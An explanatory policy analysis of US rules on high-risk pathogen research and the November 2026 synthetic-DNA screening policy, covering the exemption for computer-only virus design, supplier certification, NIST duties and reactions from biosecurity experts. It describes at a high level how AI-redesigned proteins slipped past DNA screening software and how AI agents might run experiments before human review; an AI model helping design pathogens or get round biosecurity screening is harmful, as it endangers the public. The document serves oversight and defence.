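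Suppose a federally funded team wants to know how an animal virus might come to spread more easily among people. The team trains an AI model to predict which changes would help the virus spread, uses the model to design a new version, and then requests funding to build and test it. The table shows how the rules treat each step, assuming the finished virus could do serious harm.

| Step | 2024 pathogen policy | July 2026 research policy | July 2026 policy, with a partner in a country of concern |
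|---|---|---|---|
| **Train the model** | Voluntary risk assessment | Allowed | Banned |
| **Design the virus** | Voluntary risk assessment | Allowed | Banned |
| **Build and test it** | Allowed if the department approved | Banned | Banned |

If the team instead proposed a laboratory test that could produce a more transmissible virus but was unlikely to, the project would probably count as potential DGOF research and go to the review body. If the team gave the design to a private company that took no federal money, the policy would not stop the company from building the virus.

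A design is equally dangerous whoever helps to produce it, so danger explains little of the last column of the table. The administration was willing to restrict computer work when a foreign rival might benefit, but not when American scientists did it alone.

Institutions must check even computer-only projects against the definitions, because the requirement covers all life-science research and OSTP includes bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyze biological data) in that category. However, the definition of DGOF requires work with a biological agent, and a computer file is not one, so a scientist designing viruses on a computer could normally sign the negative statement truthfully.

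The exemption for computer-only research predates the July 2026 ban and did not originate in Trump's enthusiasm for AI. In 2022 the NSABB discussed software that might identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*, and the 2024 policy left such work outside its binding rules.

For permitted research, the new policy omits the 2024 advice that scientists voluntarily assess the risks of computer-only projects. Instead, OSTP promised to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Monitoring is the group's only stated job, although Nextgov describes it as an oversight body. The group has no deadline, no required report and no power to stop a project.

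### Is the line in the right place?

The policy does not explain why OSTP exempted computer-only work, but there are good arguments for the exemption. A computer file cannot infect a laboratory worker, and many designs would fail if someone built them. Software that predicts how a virus might change could also help scientists choose a vaccine. Banning computer modeling would have removed the alternative that some critics of gain-of-function research preferred. Wain-Hobson, who wants strict limits on laboratory work, accepted the exemption.

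Restrictions on computational work would also be harder to enforce. An experiment on a dangerous pathogen needs a suitable laboratory, trained staff and physical samples, all of which an institution can inspect, but a scientist can change the purpose of a computer project without buying anything or changing rooms. An agency could still refuse to fund a proposal whose stated aim was to design a more dangerous virus, so the difficulty of enforcement is a stronger argument against policing all biological software than against a narrow ban.

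The administration also had its own reasons not to restrict AI. In November 2025 it had launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and biotechnology was one of the program's priorities. Restrictions on designing biological agents might have slowed research that the White House was promoting.

Fleetwood finds the exemption as objectionable as the "potential" category. He argues that it lets the government pay for designs with all seven of the banned properties, including better transmission and resistance to vaccines. OSTP says it judges research by its possible consequences, but the exemption is inconsistent with this because it gives more weight to the method. The definition of harmful consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself, and a working design for a dangerous virus would be an obvious example.

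Biosecurity researchers had raised a related concern in a 2024 opinion article, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They praised that year's pathogen policy as the most robust of its kind in the world, but wanted the government to set rules for computational tools, including AI, because these tools make it easier to create toxins and "designer microbes".

Their concern has become more pressing as AI systems take on more of the work. NTI's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* warns that AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment and robots. A federally funded laboratory would still break the rules if its equipment made a banned virus. But the policy depends on a scientist considering the risks between design and experiment, and an automated system might design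 and run an experiment before anyone looked at the design.

Three days after the policy came out, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, made a similar point about software. Its brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), warned that general AI systems and specialized biological tools may together have capabilities that tests of either one alone would miss. The brief describes these concerns as preliminary and is not evidence that anyone has used such a combination to cause harm, but it gives OSTP's monitoring group something specific to examine.

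The line makes most sense as protection against accidents, since a design that stays on a computer cannot leak from a laboratory and start an outbreak. It offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, because someone could steal a design, or read it in a journal, and build it without a federal grant. A ban on designs would keep the government from paying for the most dangerous ones, but private companies and foreign scientists could still make them.

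### How scientists responded

Scientific societies paid more attention to the laboratory rules. The day after the release, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) said that the definitions were broad, the difference between the two categories was ambiguous and the penalties were high. It predicted that the ban would make the country less prepared for infectious disease. In CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. But he welcomed the policy as a step toward getting other countries to meet American standards.

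Wain-Hobson dismissed ASM's objections as "nonsense", partly because the seven categories resemble those in a 2004 National Research Council report. Scientists were used to those categories triggering extra review, but the new policy makes them grounds for refusing funding, so the exact boundaries of each category matter much more.

Even some supporters of tighter rules were unsure about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said agencies might carry out the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought officials meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. Wain-Hobson replied that NIH had no reason to discourage research it pays for.

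In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the preparedness office ASPR says that the policy replaces several complex and subjective sets of rules with "a single, clear standard", and that OSTP did not intend to impede basic or applied research. A single standard could be easier to follow, but it will not be clear until agencies explain how to tell a substantial risk from a smaller one.

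### What is in force

OSTP's deadlines for that explanation are confusing. One part of the policy gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance suited to their own work. Another part gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The two instructions may refer to different documents. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120 days. So does *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biological societies, but it counts from the policy's release, which would move the deadline to 25 November.

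| Task | Time allowed | Due date, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| **Set up the government-wide review body** | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| **Publish the list of entities of concern, as appropriate** | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| **Issue guidance to research institutions** | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| **Issue each department's own guidance** | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |
| **Set up institutions' committees and training** | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

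NIH appears to have missed the November date. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance on the policy. The page was otherwise current, listing NIH notices from 13 November (on DNA screening) and 16 November, but it did not mention the review body or a list of entities of concern. It mainly covers NIH's rules, so another agency may have acted without appearing there. The Executive Office of the President must approve every agency's plan, which could delay them all.

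The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place, even for projects that the new policy might allow. NIH says the government will then lift the suspension, and flagged projects can go through review. Computer-only projects that involve no foreign entity of concern do not have to wait, because the ban does not apply to them.

Universities must set up their committees, appoint the responsible official and create annual training by 16 January 2027. Departments have until the same day to issue their own guidance, so universities have to prepare without knowing exactly what agencies will expect. NIH is also considering a separate draft policy that would extend its biosafety rules to a wider range of hazardous research and change the duties of universities' existing biosafety committees. Public comments on that draft closed on 19 October.

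## The November 2026 DNA screening policy

The July research policy allows federally funded scientists to design a dangerous virus on a computer but bars federal funding for building it. Building the virus usually requires buying DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules for such purchases, the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, to replace the 2024 screening framework.

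President Trump called for the replacement policy in his May 2025 order on pathogen research, and it carries that order's penalties. But officials also cited the growing use of AI in biology, a reason for screening that the order did not give. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of *Science* magazine's coverage. That puts the last stage in October 2027.

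### What suppliers have to do

Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists what a company must do to qualify:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener (a system that looks for sequences of concern) that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified;
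- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Certification replaces the signed attestations of the 2024 framework. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had drafted an attestation form, and buyers could consult the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening is real progress.

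### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose a university laboratory with an NIH grant needs a gene 1,200 nucleotides long to study an enzyme that breaks down plastic. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026), a review of the Senate's screening bill, gives prices of 7 to 9 cents per base pair at some companies, so the gene would cost about $100.

The laboratory first needs to choose a supplier that has a certificate, instead of one that has signed an attestation, as the 2024 framework required. This should take the laboratory about the same effort, but the supplier has to pass tests to get the certificate.

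The supplier then checks the sequence. In 2024 it could use commercial, open-source or in-house software, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The software examined each stretch of 200 nucleotides. The supplier must now use a screening tool that NIST has verified. The threshold is now 50 nucleotides, a change the 2024 framework had already scheduled for October 2026.

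The enzyme gene matches no dangerous sequence. Under the old rules, the supplier confirmed only the buyer's identity unless the order was flagged. If it was, the supplier also asked whether the buyer had a legitimate need and whether the institution had a suitable purpose. The Congressional Research Service writes that certified suppliers will verify "the legitimacy of customers and sequences ordered", which suggests that routine buyers may have to show more than their identity. How much more will probably depend on NIST's standards. A new group with no publications could wait longer for the gene than an established university laboratory, which may hardly notice the change.

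If the software had flagged the gene by mistake in 2024, an employee of the supplier would have asked the customer about the project, accepted the answer and shipped the order. The supplier would not have told the government, because suppliers reported only orders that still looked suspicious after this check. Under the new policy, the screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.

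By NTI's description, a harmless order could therefore lead to a report to the FBI even if the supplier clears it up with one email. Most flagged orders are innocent, so investigators could receive many useless reports. But if a few screeners served most of the industry, their reports could reveal patterns that no single supplier would see. The AI Action Plan had called for suppliers to find such patterns by sharing data. NIST is responsible for standardizing how and when companies report, and its choices will determine how useful the reports are.

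The supplier ships the gene and keeps the record for eight years instead of three. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already kept records for eight years, so the change mostly affects other companies.

The biggest change for the university comes if someone in the laboratory buys the gene from a cheaper company without a certificate. The gene is still harmless, but the purchase now exposes the whole university to the 2025 order's penalties, from fraud claims to a loss of federal life-science money for up to five years. Because a $100 purchase could put far larger sums at risk, universities have good reason to stop letting individual scientists order DNA themselves. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects a great deal of extra work for university biosafety officers.

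### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

The 2024 framework would have required benchtop synthesizers to check sequences starting in October 2026. The new policy goes further by requiring them to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The operator of an outside screener can update it for all users at once, which is an advantage over software that came with the machine. But the laboratory has to send its designs to someone else, which a company with valuable trade secrets may dislike. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

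These controls apply only to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many older machines are in use and could still be misused. The government encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back old machines or accept them as trade-ins. A manufacturer might do this to sell a replacement, but an owner who wants to avoid screening has no reason to accept the offer.

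There may also be too few people to carry out the part of the policy on benchtop synthesizers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that supports biosecurity projects, welcomed the policy as "a big step". As far as they could tell, though, nobody anywhere was working full-time on securing these machines.

### What NIST has to do by October 2027

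NIST must write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It must also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an attacker would ("red-teaming").

Suppliers have wanted an official list for years. NIST also has to provide the guidance that Ram found missing in October 2026 on how to flag sequences by their function, but suppliers will have to wait for it.

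The tasks also have to happen in order. NIST can't verify a screener until it has a standard to test it against, and a supplier can't qualify until it has a verified screener to use. If NIST finishes late, the government may have to postpone the purchasing rule, accept weaker proof for a while, or leave grantees with very few places to buy DNA.

NIST had not published its standards for the 2024 framework when Trump revoked the order behind them, but the agency is in a better position this time. It has a program on the subject, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Mehta and Hopkins describe its benchmarks for screening systems as "maturing". They also recommend expanding the industry that sells screening as a service, which would help small suppliers because they could buy access to a verified screener instead of developing their own.

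Funding for NIST's work is less certain. The policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money was secure and noted how much NIST has to do in a short time. The House bill on NIST standards would not increase the agency's budget either.

A national standard also creates a risk that more funding would not remove. If every verified screener relies on the same list and algorithm, they may all miss the same sequence. Screening varied more under the old patchwork, but an attacker needed only one weak supplier. A common minimum is therefore probably safer, as long as NIST keeps looking for weaknesses in it.

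### The study that found a gap in screening software

The Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, five months after Trump's order, had already shown why this testing matters. Some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software of the kind that DNA suppliers use. The researchers tested the sequences only on computers.

Software developers wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The improved software still missed about 3% of the problematic sequences, according to Franz's article in the Washington Examiner.

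The study found a weakness in the screening software but did not establish how much it would help an attacker. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. A protein that looks plausible on a computer may do nothing in a cell, so some of the sequences that got through may have been harmless. The study also dealt with individual proteins, and making a working virus is a much larger task.

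The 3% figure describes the designs in this study, and the repaired software might miss a larger share of the sequences that later AI tools produce. Updates also help only if suppliers install them. The Hindustan Times article argues that someone has to pay for regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. No government body did all of this under the 2024 framework. The new policy gives NIST much of the work, at least for suppliers that want a certificate.

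NIST's algorithm could develop into the AI-based screening that CSIS had called for. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect new sequences of concern designed with AI. More recently, Monrad and colleagues warned that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless developers update them.

The policy gives officials general authority to test screeners with AI-designed sequences, but it is not clear that they must. NTI wants Congress to authorize such tests. Its summary of the policy mentions red-teaming but gives no details of what the tests will contain. The study came out more than a year before the policy, so officials had time to consider it, but there is no public evidence that it changed the policy's text.

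### What came from the 2025 order and what came from AI policy

Trump issued the screening policy under his 2025 order on dangerous research, but many of its parts are older than that order or come from elsewhere.

| Part of the November 2026 policy | Where it appeared earlier |
|---|---|
| **Grantees must buy from suppliers that screen** | The 2023 AI order; repeated in the 2025 order |
| **50-nucleotide threshold** | HHS guidance of 2023 |
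| **NIST standards and tests of screening systems** | The 2023 AI order, which gave the tests to DHS; neither was in the 2025 order |
| **Records kept for eight years** | The main industry group's own practice |
| **Link to fraud law and loss of funding for up to five years** | The 2025 order |
| **Review at least every four years** | The 2025 order |

The 2025 order's clearest contribution is what can happen to a university that breaks the rule.

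AI policy contributed more to how the government checks suppliers, because the November 2026 policy restored the technical standards and stress tests from Biden's order, with NIST in charge of both.

The policy's rejection of self-reporting, like the AI Action Plan's, has two origins. The gain-of-function dispute made criticism of self-reporting politically useful to Republicans, and a signed form was also a weak safeguard against AI-designed sequences for reasons unrelated to Wuhan.

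The official reasons for screening also changed again. The AI argument, which the 2025 order had dropped, has returned. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new policy takes account of "the convergence of AI and biology". The policy's preamble adds that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, a commercial reason that the 2025 clause on screening did not give.

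### Buyers and methods outside the policy

*Science* described the reaction of biosecurity experts as "tempered praise", in a line reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire. Esvelt credited the government for acting and thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some of the key wording vague.

His main reservation, which NTI shares, is that the purchasing rule covers only people who take federal money, so a private laboratory can still buy from a company that does not screen. In 2025, Trump had asked OSTP for a strategy to extend DNA screening to such buyers. On this point, the policy states that agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", which NTI calls an aspiration with no means of enforcement. Bills in both chambers would cover private buyers.

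Esvelt hopes suppliers will apply the same checks to every customer. A company with many university customers might plausibly do so, since running two systems would be awkward and a single failure could damage its reputation. But a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and may attract customers who dislike the new checks.

Certification could make this problem slightly worse. Monrad and colleagues want enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. But honest buyers need to know which companies have certificates, and a public list would also show which ones do not. This is an argument for covering every supplier, because a partial rule reveals more about which suppliers are not covered.

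Orders shorter than 50 nucleotides also fall outside the screening requirement, which Esvelt considers a weakness.

Gronvall objects more broadly that the policy applies only in the United States and that people can alter DNA without having it made from scratch. The policy may have more reach abroad than this suggests, since foreign suppliers will need a certificate to sell to American grantees. Mehta and Hopkins think that access to the American market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty. Gronvall's point about altering existing DNA is harder to answer. The July research policy covers dangerous experiments that do this, but only if they have federal funding. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic of any origin.

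### Duties for suppliers and buyers, not AI developers

If a federally funded scientist uses a commercial AI model to design a dangerous protein and then orders the DNA for it, the scientist must use a certified supplier. The supplier must screen the order and report it if the screening flags it. The company that built the model has no duty under the policy, so it does not have to test whether the model can produce such designs, watch for people who request them or warn the supplier.

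AI developers would have duties only if they entered the screening business. A company will need NIST's approval before certified suppliers can use its AI software to check DNA orders, but it won't need approval for AI software that designs the DNA.

This arrangement is practical because the check works the same way whichever model produced the design. But it depends entirely on recognizing a dangerous sequence when someone orders it, and the 2025 study showed that AI can make this harder. If a developer's next model produces designs that screeners miss, NIST and the suppliers will have to find the problem and pay to fix it.
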